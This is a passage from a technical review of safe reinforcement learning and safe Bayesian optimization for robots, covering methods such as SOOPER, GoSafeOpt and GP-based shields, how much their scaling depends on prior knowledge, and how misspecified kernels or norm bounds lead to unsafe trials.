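This value is far too cautious for practical use. With q = 0.99, six state variables, β = 3 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 10,000 C. Even if ‖s‖ is only 0.001 at every step, the penalties add up to about 1,000 C over an episode, while the true cost cannot exceed 100 C, so the fallback policy would take over at the first step of every episode. In the experiments, the team chose the value of λ instead. On a simulated cart with a pole, larger values made the method keep to the budget more reliably, with little loss of performance.

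### A planning problem that ends at the switch

The running check keeps the machine safe, but it does not train the learner to avoid switching to the fallback. Between episodes, SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the learned model, where it can try anything without harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would trigger this switch. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected from that point. The learner therefore favors an action that triggers the switch only if the fallback is expected to do well afterward.

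Because unsafe runs end early, this planning problem has no separate cost constraint, and standard reinforcement learning can solve it. The learner also gets a bonus proportional to ‖s‖, which draws it toward states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states shrink the penalty in F, so more actions pass the check in later episodes. Earlier methods often needed a separate exploration phase to collect such data, during which the machine could perform arbitrarily badly.

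Wendl and colleagues also tried a variant in which simulated runs continued past the switch to the fallback. This variant kept incurring high costs on the cart-pole and race car tasks because the learner got no signal that its actions would trigger the fallback. When simulated runs ended at the switch, the machine needed the fallback less and less as training went on.

The team proved two theorems. Both assume that the true dynamics have a norm below a known B, that the model's intervals are calibrated, that the noise is Gaussian, and that known constants bound the slopes of the dynamics, reward and cost. They also assume a safe fallback policy. With probability at least 1 − δ:

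- The expected cost stays within budget in every episode.
- The regret, which is the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy, grows no faster than γ^(7/2) √N. Here γ is the information gain after about N log N measurements.

The assumption about the fallback is strong because it requires the fallback, from every state, to incur no more cost than the best safe policy would. Otherwise, the check could block that policy even if the learner knew the dynamics perfectly.

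The regret bound also depends heavily on the kernel. The average loss per episode goes to zero only if γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), up to logarithmic factors. This condition is so strict because the bound contains the sixth power of β, which grows like √γ. For a Matérn kernel with d inputs, the condition is ν > 3d. A car with six states and two commands would need ν above 24, whereas the drone's kernel had ν = 3/2. The squared-exponential kernel meets the condition in any dimension, but its bound contains a large power of log N.

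The fallback policy makes exploration safe from the first episode, but, like a better prior mean, it does not change γ, so the bound still grows just as steeply with the number of inputs.

### From simulated walkers to a real race car

The experiments replace the GP with an ensemble of neural networks and use the networks' disagreement as the standard deviation. This makes large systems feasible, but the theorems do not certify the results. No known norm bound applies to the ensemble, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. The theorem also assumes that F is exact, but in the experiments F is a neural network that the learner fits to simulated runs.

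Wendl and colleagues first tested transfer on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, controlling each of two walking robots, steering a point robot among obstacles, and driving a race car. In most tasks, the fallback came from simulators whose physical parameters, such as motor strength or pole length, were different from those in the test. For the race car, the models differed in structure, since the fallback came from a model without tyre forces and was tested in one with them.

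On each of the five tasks, SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. Each cost was an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget. All methods started from the same pretrained policy, so the comparison shows that SOOPER uses such a policy well, but not how much the policy itself contributed.

The method also tolerated noise that its theorem excludes. The team added uniform disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1. The fallback policies were trained without such disturbances, yet the costs stayed within budget.

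In another test, the learner observed the cart and pole only through three consecutive 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images. A network pretrained under different dynamics compressed the images into a short list of numbers, and SOOPER learned the dynamics of those numbers. SOOPER stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible performance. A GP would have failed on the 12,288 raw pixel values, so the result depended on the pretrained network as well as the fallback policy.

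The most direct evidence comes from a test of SOOPER on a real race car of the kind that Vignola and colleagues used. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its motors and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. Each collision had a cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on textbook car physics. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward while the measured cost stayed within budget throughout learning.

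Recorded data can replace the simulator for training the fallback policy. The team collected about ten minutes of driving, or 25,000 steps, and trained a fallback policy on these data with penalties for model uncertainty. SOOPER again improved on the fallback and met the constraint in five repetitions. Simulation still supplied the first safe behaviour, because the car used the simulator-trained policy to collect the data.

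### A list of policies for a family of tasks

When the new system belongs to a known family, the learner can choose among finished policies instead of learning a model. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, by Ni and Kamgarpour, prepares such a list in simulation:

1. Sample many tasks and keep enough of them that almost every new task will be close to one on the list. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in their rewards, costs, starting states or transition probabilities.
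2. Compute a nearly optimal policy for each task kept.
3. Compute one further policy that is safe on all of them with a margin ξ.
4. Record the reward and safety that the policies achieve on each task.

On a new task, the learner picks the policy with the highest recorded reward as its candidate. The candidate may be unsafe on this task, so for each episode the learner chooses the candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise. At first α is zero. If the average reward or safety differs from the recorded values by more than chance would explain, the learner discards the candidate and tries the next. If the averages keep matching the records, it raises α.

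The safety guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole. With q = 0.9, a policy's safety value in the paper's notation lies between −10 and 10 and must be at least zero. Suppose the safe policy has a value of 1. If approximation errors are negligible, α first rises to 1/21. Even with the worst possible candidate, the mixture's value is (20 × 1 − 10)/21, or about 0.5, so it is safe on average. But one episode in 21 runs the candidate, which might have a safety value of −10. This is acceptable for damage that accumulates, such as wear, but not where a single crash is fatal.

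Each later increase multiplies the odds of running the candidate by about 1.5, so α reaches 99% after another 19 increases. But the waits are long. With δ = 1% and ten million planned episodes, the algorithm's formula requires about 71,000 episodes before the first increase. That is too many for a real robot, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing what the number of trials depends on.

Without training on related tasks, the best earlier bound for safe learning grows with |S|²|A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Ni and Kamgarpour replace this factor with the complexity of the task distribution, which is the smallest number of tasks such that a new task is close to at least one of them with probability 1 − δ. In a grid of 49 cells with four moves, |S|²|A| is 9,604. With continuous states, |S|²|A| is infinite, but the complexity of the task distribution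 can still be finite.

The dimension problem then applies to the hidden properties in which tasks differ, rather than to the states. For a final policy within ε of the best, "close" means a distance of about ξε(1 − q)³, which is 0.0001 for ξ = 1, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.9. If the tasks differ in one parameter spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the distance between two tasks is the difference in that parameter, about 5,000 tasks cover the family. With two such parameters, it takes 25 million. The approach is therefore useful when the tasks cluster tightly or differ in very few ways. According to the paper, training brings little benefit for widely spread families.

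A matching lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. For some task families, every algorithm needs as many samples as this one, up to logarithmic factors, even if it can query any state and action directly. The number of samples required grows at least as fast as 1/ξ², so halving the fallback's safety margin ξ at least quadruples it.

This approach depends on one policy being safe on all tasks in the family. The policy reacts only to the current state, so it cannot first identify the task. If two tasks require opposite commands in the same state to avoid a collision, no such policy exists.

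The experiment met this assumption easily. An agent had to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells, and the tasks differed only in how often a random move replaced the intended one. The best route was a shortcut between two unsafe columns when random moves were rare, and a detour along the edge when they were more frequent. A policy that is safe at the highest rate of random moves is safe at all lower rates, so the researchers could compute the safe policy directly.

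Ni and Kamgarpour's method and three others all explored safely on ten new tasks, starting from that same policy. Their method had about half the regret of the best of the other three. The test had 49 cells and one hidden number, so it confirms that the algorithm works but cannot show how it scales.

### A fallback controller with a certified region

SOOPER and the policy list both limit an average cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead requires every state in a run to stay within the limits, with high probability. It also requires more of the fallback, which must be a linear controller that keeps the system inside a known region of states, whatever the disturbances.

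A GP learns the dynamics, and a neural network proposes each action. Before the machine carries out the action, a shield uses uncertainty ellipsoids to check that the fallback controller could then bring the machine safely back to the known region. If the check fails, the fallback controller acts instead. Koller and colleagues made a similar check, but they had to optimise a sequence of simple controllers for the return. This shield always uses the fallback controller for the return, so it can supervise any policy.

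If each check is wrong with probability at most 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe with probability at least 90%. However, the ellipsoids are smaller than this calculation requires, because their size comes from a one-dimensional normal distribution. For a cart with a pole, which has four state variables, such an ellipsoid contains 99.2% of the distribution instead of 99.99%. The theorem also assumes that the predicted states are close to normally distributed and that the GP is calibrated.

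In ten simulated tasks, the shielded policies had no violations at the end of training. The table compares five of the tasks with DMPS, an earlier shield that knows the exact dynamics, and with CPO, which limits only the average cost:

| Task | Reward with GP shield | Reward with DMPS | Reward with CPO | Safety rate of CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pole on a cart at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
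| car climbing out of a valley | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| navigation past a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 | 97.4% |
| hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

The shield often matched a method with access to the dynamics, but on the first task it was so cautious that it lost most of the reward. Early in training, before the GP was calibrated, the shield also failed to prevent some violations. The GP started from the assumption that the state does not change and fitted its kernel to data from the same run, so its first intervals were based on little evidence. SOOPER avoids this weakness by starting with a set of models assumed to contain the true system.

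The certified region for the hopping robot, which has 11 observed state variables, was too small, so the shield intervened at every step. This happened even though Goodall and Belardinelli derived the fallback controller from the same simulator they used for the test, which meant there was no sim-to-real gap. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward of 1,000 for not falling, but the learned policy never controlled it.

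## How much of the scaling comes from prior knowledge

Goodall and Belardinelli's hopping robot had 11 state variables and stayed upright, but its fallback controller chose every action. Calling this safe learning in 11 dimensions would describe the robot correctly and the learning wrongly. A claim that a method scales can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- The learner needs fewer trials for the same problem. Researchers can show this by running one algorithm on one system with and without the prior.
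- The learner can handle a system with more states, although it still tunes only a few numbers. The evidence would be a series of ever larger systems on which the number of trials stays about the same.
- The learner can learn more, such as a function with more inputs or a controller with more free parameters. Here researchers have to increase that number step by step, with and without the prior, and compare how fast the number of trials grows.

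Suppose a learner without the prior needs 50 trials to tune two gains and 400 to tune four. If the prior cuts these numbers to 10 and 80, it saves 80% of the trials, but doubling the number of gains still multiplies the trials needed by eight. If it cuts them to 10 and 20, doubling the gains only doubles the trials, so the prior has changed the scaling. An experiment with four gains and no comparison cannot distinguish the two cases.

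### A robot arm with a few settings

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, tuned controllers for a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. Their algorithm extends SafeOpt so that it can reach safe regions that are not connected to the starting set. It alternates between two kinds of trial:

1. In local exploration, it tests certified settings, as SafeOpt does. It also records every state the arm passes through. If a setting is safe for a whole run, it is also safe from any state along the way, so it can serve as a backup there.
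2. In global exploration, it tries a setting that it cannot certify and compares the arm's state with the recorded states at every check. If no recorded state is close enough, it switches to a backup. If the run ends without a switch, the new setting counts as safe, and local exploration can continue from there.

A recorded state x′ with backup setting a′ is close enough to the current state x if

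l(a′) ≥ L (distance(x, x′) + Ξ)

Here l(a′) is the lower end of the interval for the backup's safety margin, L limits how fast the margin changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between measurements. With l(a′) = 0.5, L = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the arm may be up to 0.2 away from the recorded state.

GoSafeOpt's predecessor, *GoSafe* (2021), explored the state space actively, which becomes impractical beyond about three state dimensions. GoSafeOpt can handle larger systems because it uses only states that the arm visits anyway. Ordinary SafeOpt can also tune a system with many states, because it doesn't use them, but GoSafeOpt adds the ability to leave the starting region on such a system.

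Sukhija and colleagues tuned only a few parameters. They call their simulated tasks eight-dimensional and eleven-dimensional, but these figures count states as well as parameters. The first task has six states (the position and velocity of the arm's hand) and two parameters. The second has a seventh state, for progress along a path, and four parameters. The team deliberately did not address very high-dimensional parameter spaces.

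Tuning only two parameters, q and r, was enough in the first task because the controller was based on physics. It uses a model of the arm to compensate for gravity and for forces caused by the arm's motion. The rest of the controller is a feedback gain K with 3 × 6 = 18 entries, which linear-quadratic control computes from a weight of 10^q on errors and a weight of 10^(r−2) on commands.

The function the GP was learning varied in only one direction, even though the GP had two inputs. Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves the gain K unchanged, so K depends only on q − r. By the same argument, the four-parameter task had three effective parameters.

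In the two-parameter task, GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best result from a grid search, while SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting policy. About 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, or roughly four unsafe trials across 20 runs of 200 trials each. In the four-parameter task, it had no unsafe trials. An optimiser that only discourages unsafe settings performed about as well on that task but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

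On the real arm, the learner tuned three stiffness factors between 0 and 1.2, where 1 is the manufacturer's setting. The stiffness determined the damping. Starting from 0.6 in each direction, GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a SafeOpt variant in 50 trials, with no violations in three runs. Its best value in two directions was 1.2, the top of the range, so the manufacturer's tuning had already supplied the right order of magnitude.

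The team also drew prior knowledge from a simulator, using it to find ranges for the kernel parameters, β and the distance rule for backups. They then fine-tuned the remaining parameters in controlled experiments on the arm, so a fair count of trials would add those experiments to the 50.

For the backup check, the team also fitted a GP to settings and states together, which gave it nine inputs on the real arm. This made the learned function larger, but the learner did not have to explore all nine dimensions, because each trial typically supplied 50 to 100 states along the arm's path and the check only had to detect states near those.

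Later work on the same arm keeps this structure. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) replaces the GP with an estimator that needs less computation, but it still tunes an impedance controller, with a lengthscale of 0.05 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.75 chosen beforehand. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) starts from a single safe setting and tunes the same two weights in simulation, so its problem also has one effective parameter.

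### A walking robot with 24 states and six gains

*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, whose angles and speeds make up the 24 states. The learner tuned six gains, and five more numbers described the gait.

Most of the walking came from physics. One controller plans how the body and feet should move, using a simplified model of the robot as an inverted pendulum. Another uses more detailed equations to convert the plan into joint torques τ* that respect the limits of friction with the ground. The robot then applies

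torque = τ* + k_p (planned angle − angle) + k_d (planned speed − speed)

The learner tuned only the feedback gains k_p and k_d. Two full gain matrices for 12 joints would have 288 entries, but the team reduced them to three pairs of gains. Feedback was still necessary because the torques τ* alone did not produce the desired motion on the real robot, since the equations leave out motor behaviour and joint friction.

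The team started with roughly hand-tuned gains and defined a run as safe if the joint-angle error stayed below a threshold. On the real robot, the algorithm found good gains for trotting and crawling in 50 steps, without exceeding the threshold in any of three repetitions. The tuned robot recovered better from pushes and from slipping with socks on its feet.

The five gait numbers added less to the learning problem than five dimensions normally would, because the robot trained on only two gaits, which are two points in that five-dimensional space. The learner suggested reasonably good gains for two further gaits, but training on two points gives little evidence of how well it would cover the rest of the space.

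The simulations also show how much safety the controller provided before any safe learning. An optimiser that ignored the safety limit broke it in only 4.7% of trials for trotting and 8% for crawling. Since the reward and the safety limit both measured tracking error, searching for better performance also led toward safe controller gains. The safe algorithms had no violations in ten repetitions, so they helped, but most of the settings that looked promising were safe anyway.

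The theorem cannot explain why 50 steps were enough, because its bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the number of candidate settings. Ten values for each of six gains give 10⁶ settings, and the square of that is 10¹².

### A simulator as the prior for a neural network

A larger learned function appears in SIM-FSVGD, a method from Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference*. It trains neural networks to predict the next state of a system, and it uses a simulator as a prior for their predictions:

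1. Draw the simulator's physical parameters at random from plausible ranges, and compute its predictions at a random set of states and commands.
2. Add a random function from a zero-mean GP, which represents the sim-to-real gap.
3. Repeat this many times, then calculate the mean and covariance of the results. These define a normal distribution over the predictions at those inputs.
4. Train several networks to fit the real data while staying plausible under this distribution. An additional term keeps the networks from becoming identical, so that their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

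The covariance in step 3 is like the one Wang, Kim and Kaelbling estimated from earlier machines, but it comes from simulated systems. The method needs only the simulator's output, not a formula for the simulator.

The team tested it on a remote-controlled car with six physical states. Because the car responds to commands with a delay of about 80 milliseconds, they added the last three commands to the state. Each command has two numbers, so the state grew to 12 dimensions and the model had 14 inputs. But six of the 12 outputs are stored commands whose next values are already known, so the model only had to learn the other six.

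The simulator used a simple bicycle model without tyre forces, even though the real car drifted. With little data, networks with the simulator prior had a negative log-likelihood orders of magnitude lower than the same kind of network with a generic prior. This score penalises both inaccurate predictions and false confidence. With more data, the two performed similarly.

This is good evidence that a prior can save data at a fixed dimension. Removing the GP that models the sim-to-real gap made the results worse, so treating the simulator as imperfect also helped. In reinforcement learning, the car learned to park with a drift using less than half the data that the best earlier method needed. But none of these experiments had a safety limit, and the comparison of models used randomly sampled data that a cautious explorer could not have collected.

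### Eight systems side by side

The table compares these three demonstrations with five systems from earlier sections. The "Taken as given" column lists the main assumptions of the relevant theorem, or of the method if there is no theorem.

| System | States | Learned or tuned | Safe start | Taken as given | β | Proof covers the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, real drone | 12 | 2 controller parameters | a stable but sluggish setting | kernel, norm bound | 2, by hand | no |
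| Koller and colleagues, simulated pendulum | 2 | 3 inputs, 2 outputs | backup controller, safe region from the true dynamics | kernel, norm bound, bounds on slopes | 2, by hand | no |
| Sukhija and colleagues, real arm | 6 | 3 stiffness factors | 0.6 of the manufacturer's stiffness | kernel, norm bound, bounds on slopes and on movement between measurements | 3, by hand | no |
| Widmer and colleagues, real quadruped | 24 | 6 gains, for 2 gaits | hand-tuned gains | as for the arm | 16, by hand | no |
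| Lew and colleagues, simulated arm | 6 | 9 inputs, 6 outputs | controller that keeps the arm in a safe set | exact features, calibrated prior, noise bound | from the theorem | only if the sampled reachable sets were exact |
| Rothfuss and colleagues, SIM-FSVGD on a real car | 12 | 14 inputs, 6 unknown outputs | none | simulator, ranges for its parameters | none | no safety theorem |
| Wendl and colleagues, simulated pole on a cart | 4 | next state, reward and cost | policy trained with other pole lengths and motor strengths | norm bound, bounds on slopes, safe fallback | uncertainty penalty set by hand | no |
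| Goodall and Belardinelli, simulated hopping robot | 11 | next state | linear controller from the exact simulator | calibrated GP, nearly normal predictions | from a one-dimensional normal distribution | no |

In that paper's notation, the quadruped's value of 16 multiplies the standard deviation directly. In GoSafeOpt's notation, the multiplier is √β, so β = 16 would multiply the standard deviation by 4.

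The system with the most states had only six gains to tune. Among the systems with a safety limit, Lew and colleagues' arm combined a fairly large learned function with the β given by the theorem, and it relied on features from a network trained on related arms.

Hand-set factors are common outside this table too. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), which introduced GoOSE, fixes the factor β at 3 because this was safe in practice and explored more efficiently than the theoretical value. Fiedler and colleagues point to newer formulas that compute β from the settings already tested, and the results are often not much larger than the usual hand-set values. These formulas still need a norm bound B, but they make it easier to run such demonstrations with a β that matches a theorem.

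### Removing the prior and keeping the algorithm

A few experiments have changed the prior while leaving the rest of the method largely the same:

| Change to the prior | Safety limit | With the original prior | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lew and colleagues: random features instead of learned ones | yes | 93.2% of runs succeed | 59.6% |
| *Global Safe Sequential Learning*, one input: no data from the old task | yes | 1.79 safe regions found | 1.00 |
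| Rai and colleagues, 16 parameters: ordinary kernel instead of simulated features | no | over 90% of runs succeed after 25 trials | 90% after 90 trials |
| Wendl and colleagues: exploring policy trained from scratch | yes | much better performance in 200 episodes | no convergence in 200 episodes |

The last row comes from a simulated navigation task in which Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER uses the pretrained policy both as the fallback and as the starting point for the exploring policy. When the team kept the pretrained policy as the fallback but trained the exploring policy from scratch, learning did not converge. The pretrained policy therefore led the robot toward the goal as well as keeping it safe.

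Another variant used a fallback that simply brakes. With the pretrained exploring policy, it stayed within the safety budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. It also used the switching rule of an earlier algorithm, SAILR, so the slower learning may not be due to the brake alone. When the exploring policy was trained from scratch, the braking variant did not converge either.

In a harder navigation task, SOOPER reached the best performance and stayed within budget when started from each of three fallback policies with different degrees of caution. But each policy was cautious enough for its sim-to-real gap, so the test shows that SOOPER can work with a poor but safe prior. The test did not include a fallback policy that was wrongly assumed to be safe.

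The results of Rai and colleagues come closest to showing that prior knowledge changes how the number of trials grows with dimension. On their real robot, the simulation-based kernels needed only a few more trials for nine parameters than for five, while the ordinary kernel succeeded much less often with nine. The gap may therefore widen with dimension, but the experiments had few runs and no safety limit. The tests of SaMBO, Rothfuss and colleagues' method for learning priors from related tasks, included a safety limit and a comparison without the learned prior, but used at most three inputs.

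Neither GoSafeOpt nor the quadruped study removed the physics-based controller. The quadruped simulation did include a mismatch, with motors that delivered only 73% or 90% of the commanded torque, depending on the leg. The safe algorithms still stayed within the limit. However, the study had no run with accurate motors for comparison, and the team had chosen starting gains that were safe despite the mismatch.

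An experiment on the simulated arm could measure how much the controller contributes. The learner would tune one number (the ratio of the two weights), then two (a stiffness and a damping shared by all directions), then six (a stiffness and a damping per direction), then all 18 entries of K. Each set of controllers contains the previous one, so every run could start from the same safe controller. For each set, researchers would run the same algorithm with an accurate model of the arm, with a model whose masses are 30% wrong, and with no model.

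Experimenters would count the trials the learner needs to reach a fixed performance, including any used to choose the kernel. If the count rises equally steeply with and without the model, the model reduces it only by a constant factor. To check safety, they could simulate each case 300 times. If no run failed, they could be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. For the quadruped, a similar test would multiply τ* by 1, 0.5 and 0 while the learner tunes the same six gains.

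### High dimensions without a physical model

Research on ordinary Bayesian optimization suggests that high dimensions were difficult partly because of a poor default prior. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) makes the typical lengthscale in the prior grow with the square root of the dimension. With this change, a standard GP outperformed specialised methods on several problems with hundreds or thousands of parameters.

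This helps because points are farther apart in higher dimensions. Two random points in a d-dimensional unit cube are typically about √(d/6) apart, which is 0.58 for two parameters and 4.1 for 100. With the drone's Matérn kernel and a lengthscale of 0.5, the correlation between such points is 0.41 in two dimensions but about 0.00001 in 100, so a measurement gives almost no information about most other settings. Increasing the lengthscale to 3.5 in 100 dimensions keeps the correlation at 0.41.

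Later papers also find that standard GPs can perform well, but they explain the earlier failures differently. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures mainly to the starting values used when fitting the lengthscales. If these are too short, the gradients almost vanish and the fit cannot improve. Better starting values solved most of the problem without a new prior. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) also reports vanishing gradients, and adds that successful methods tend to search near the best settings they have found so far.

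These results do not carry over directly to certified exploration, because a longer lengthscale is a stronger assumption about the system. With the drone's prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a lengthscale of 0.5, the prior implies that moving one setting through its whole range typically changes the safety margin by 0.33. With a lengthscale of 3.5, the typical change is only 0.10. In many machines, though, one badly chosen gain can cause instability. An ordinary optimiser can shorten the lengthscale after a bad trial, but a safe explorer has to rule out that trial beforehand.

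The quadruped study shows how much the choice of lengthscale matters. For each pair of gains, the lengthscales were 0.1 and 0.05 in simulation, but both were 0.3 on the real robot. If the gains had the same units and ranges in both settings, the longer lengthscales reduce the number of lengthscale-wide patches needed to cover the space of three pairs of gains by a factor of (3 × 6)³, or about 5,800. This reduction comes from prior knowledge, although it involves no physical model.

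### The case for using all available knowledge

Many engineers would find this reliance on prior knowledge acceptable. If a manufacturer's controller makes a robot safe to tune in 50 trials, starting with random gains for the sake of a purer experiment would be wasteful. Wendl and colleagues argue that prior knowledge is crucial because a learner without it can discover dangers only by encountering them. Someone who wants a quadruped to walk cares about how often it falls, and much less about whether the equations or the data prevented falls.

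Methods that assume no model of the dynamics also need prior knowledge. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) does without such a model, but its method still needs controls known to be safe, controls that can reset the system, and bounds on the norms of the safety and reset functions. The paper tests the method on a two-dimensional system.

Their theory also assumes that the smoothness ν of the system's probability density exceeds half the number of states, so larger systems need more smoothness. For the quadruped's 24 states, ν would have to be above 12. An engineer may well find a physical model easier to justify than that assumption.

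This is a convincing argument for using priors, provided that researchers declare them. The source of the scaling affects where else the result applies. The quadruped experiment is encouraging for another legged robot with a good motion planner and six gains to tune, but it offers little guidance for a machine with 24 unknown parameters or a robot with no working controller to start from.

A useful declaration would state how many parameters the learner adapted, which controller or simulator supplied the rest, and where the kernel, β and safe start came from. It would also count the trials used to choose the kernel, β and safe start. For GoSafeOpt, this would add the fine-tuning experiments on the arm to the 50 reported trials and, for the quadruped, include the work of finding the first safe gains by hand.

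## When the assumed smoothness is wrong

An engineer can declare the kernel, β and the safe start but choose them badly. A safe explorer becomes overconfident if the lengthscale is too long, the prior standard deviation is too small, or the norm bound B is too low. Each of these errors narrows the intervals at untried settings, which enlarges the safe set.

The drone's kernel has a prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a lengthscale of 0.2, and β is 2. If many flights at one setting have established a safety margin of 0.20, the learner may try settings up to 0.05 away. Doubling the lengthscale, halving the prior standard deviation or halving β raises that distance to 0.10. The certified region then becomes four times as large with two parameters and 64 times as large with six.

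The flights do not show which distance is right, because they all took place at one setting and so contain no information about the lengthscale. A margin of 0.20 is also unremarkable under either standard deviation. The first evidence of the mistake may be an unsafe trial. Fitting the lengthscale to a few early readings does not solve the problem. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* points out that short and long lengthscales can explain a small data set equally well, so the best-fitting one may be too long.

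Readings from the safe region can also mislead because many systems behave more smoothly there. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example x′ = ax, where a is the setting to tune and the state should stay near zero. After 100,000 steps, the starting error shrinks to less than 0.005% of its size if a = 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. Data from values of a well below one give little sign of such a steep change.

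### A kernel that excludes the true function

Raising the norm bound B does not always make up for a wrong lengthscale. Suppose the true function is a weighted sum of squared-exponential kernels with lengthscale ℓ, and the engineer assumes the same type of kernel with a longer lengthscale. The function's norm under the assumed kernel is finite only if the assumed lengthscale is below √2 ℓ, or about 1.41 ℓ. If the engineer overestimates the lengthscale by 50%, the true function lies outside the assumed function space and no value of B is correct. Fiedler and colleagues warn that choosing the right type of kernel is not enough.

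In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) tested SafeOpt with an assumed lengthscale three times too long and B set to the constraint's norm under the correct kernel. For a considerable part of a 50-trial run, more than 30% of the trials so far were unsafe. In a related test with noisy readings, SafeOpt met its safety target only when the noise was large, because the intervals then widened enough to cover the mistake.

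A wrong lengthscale is less serious with a Matérn kernel. If the engineer has the right ν, the error changes the function's norm but leaves it finite. With ν = 3/2, a lengthscale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 8, so a function with a norm of 10 may need B = 80. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with Matérn lengthscales four times too long and again saw unsafe runs. They report that 12.57% of all runs were unsafe, but only 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures conflict, because the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the average.

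Performance does not always suffer when the true function lies outside the assumed function space. When the same team used a squared-exponential kernel on functions built from a Matérn kernel with the same lengthscale, performance hardly changed. The functions had no finite norm under the assumed kernel, so the theorem did not apply, but they varied over about the distance set by its lengthscale.

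### SafeOpt with a wrong factor and a wrong norm

To see how often such mistakes lead to unsafe trials, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one input from the space of a squared-exponential kernel and scaled each to a norm of exactly 10. They set each function's safety limit slightly below its average, so part of the range was unsafe. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a slope limit 10% above the steepest true slope, then ran it 10,000 times on every function, with new noise each time and 20 trials per run.

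On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial when β was fixed at 2. With the sound formula for β, the true norm of 10 and a target failure rate of 1%, none did. Lowering the assumed norm to 2.5, with the same target, made 1,338 runs unsafe.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true norm) | B = 20 | Slope limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
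| Unsafe runs, all functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

Final performance is the value of the best setting found, scaled so that the safety limit is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%. The last column shows results for LoSBO, an algorithm that does not use B for safety.

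The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, so it is not enough that B = 2.5 seems to meet the 1% target when averaged over all functions. An engineer has only one machine, and it may behave like the worst function. The fixed factor of 2 has the same weakness. In a separate test on random data sets, its intervals missed part of the true function in 27% of cases on average, and the rate varied widely from function to function.

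The correct norm bound was safe, but it kept three runs in ten from ever starting to explore. This helps explain why experimenters prefer small factors. Many teams also fix the kernel's parameters, although *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

### Stating a bound for the residual

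This limits what a physical model can contribute to a certificate. A good nominal model h makes the residual's true norm small. In the earlier example, lowering B from 10 to 1 cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 39. But the learner computes β from the B that the engineer enters. If the engineer leaves B at 10, β is as large as it was for the whole dynamics. If the engineer trusts the model and enters 2.5 when the residual's norm is 10, the mistake is the same as in the SafeOpt test.

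A norm bound on the whole system gives only a loose bound on the residual. If the dynamics f have a kernel norm of at most 10 and the physics model h has a kernel norm of 9, the triangle inequality shows only that the norm of f − h is at most 19. To justify a smaller bound, the engineer has to know that f and h are close in that norm.

Ordinary engineering knowledge does not show this, because fine detail can dominate the norm. The effect is stronger under a squared-exponential kernel than under the drone's Matérn kernel. With the squared-exponential kernel, a ripple with a wavelength of one lengthscale can have a larger norm than a wave 10,000 times as high with a wavelength of six lengthscales. Engineers often know a system's range, typical slopes and response times, but none of these rules out such a ripple, and sensor noise would hide it.

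Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Some formulas need the function's whole frequency spectrum. Others need its exact values at chosen points, and with finitely many points they give only a lower bound. That bound is the norm of the smoothest curve through the points, and the true function may vary much more between them.

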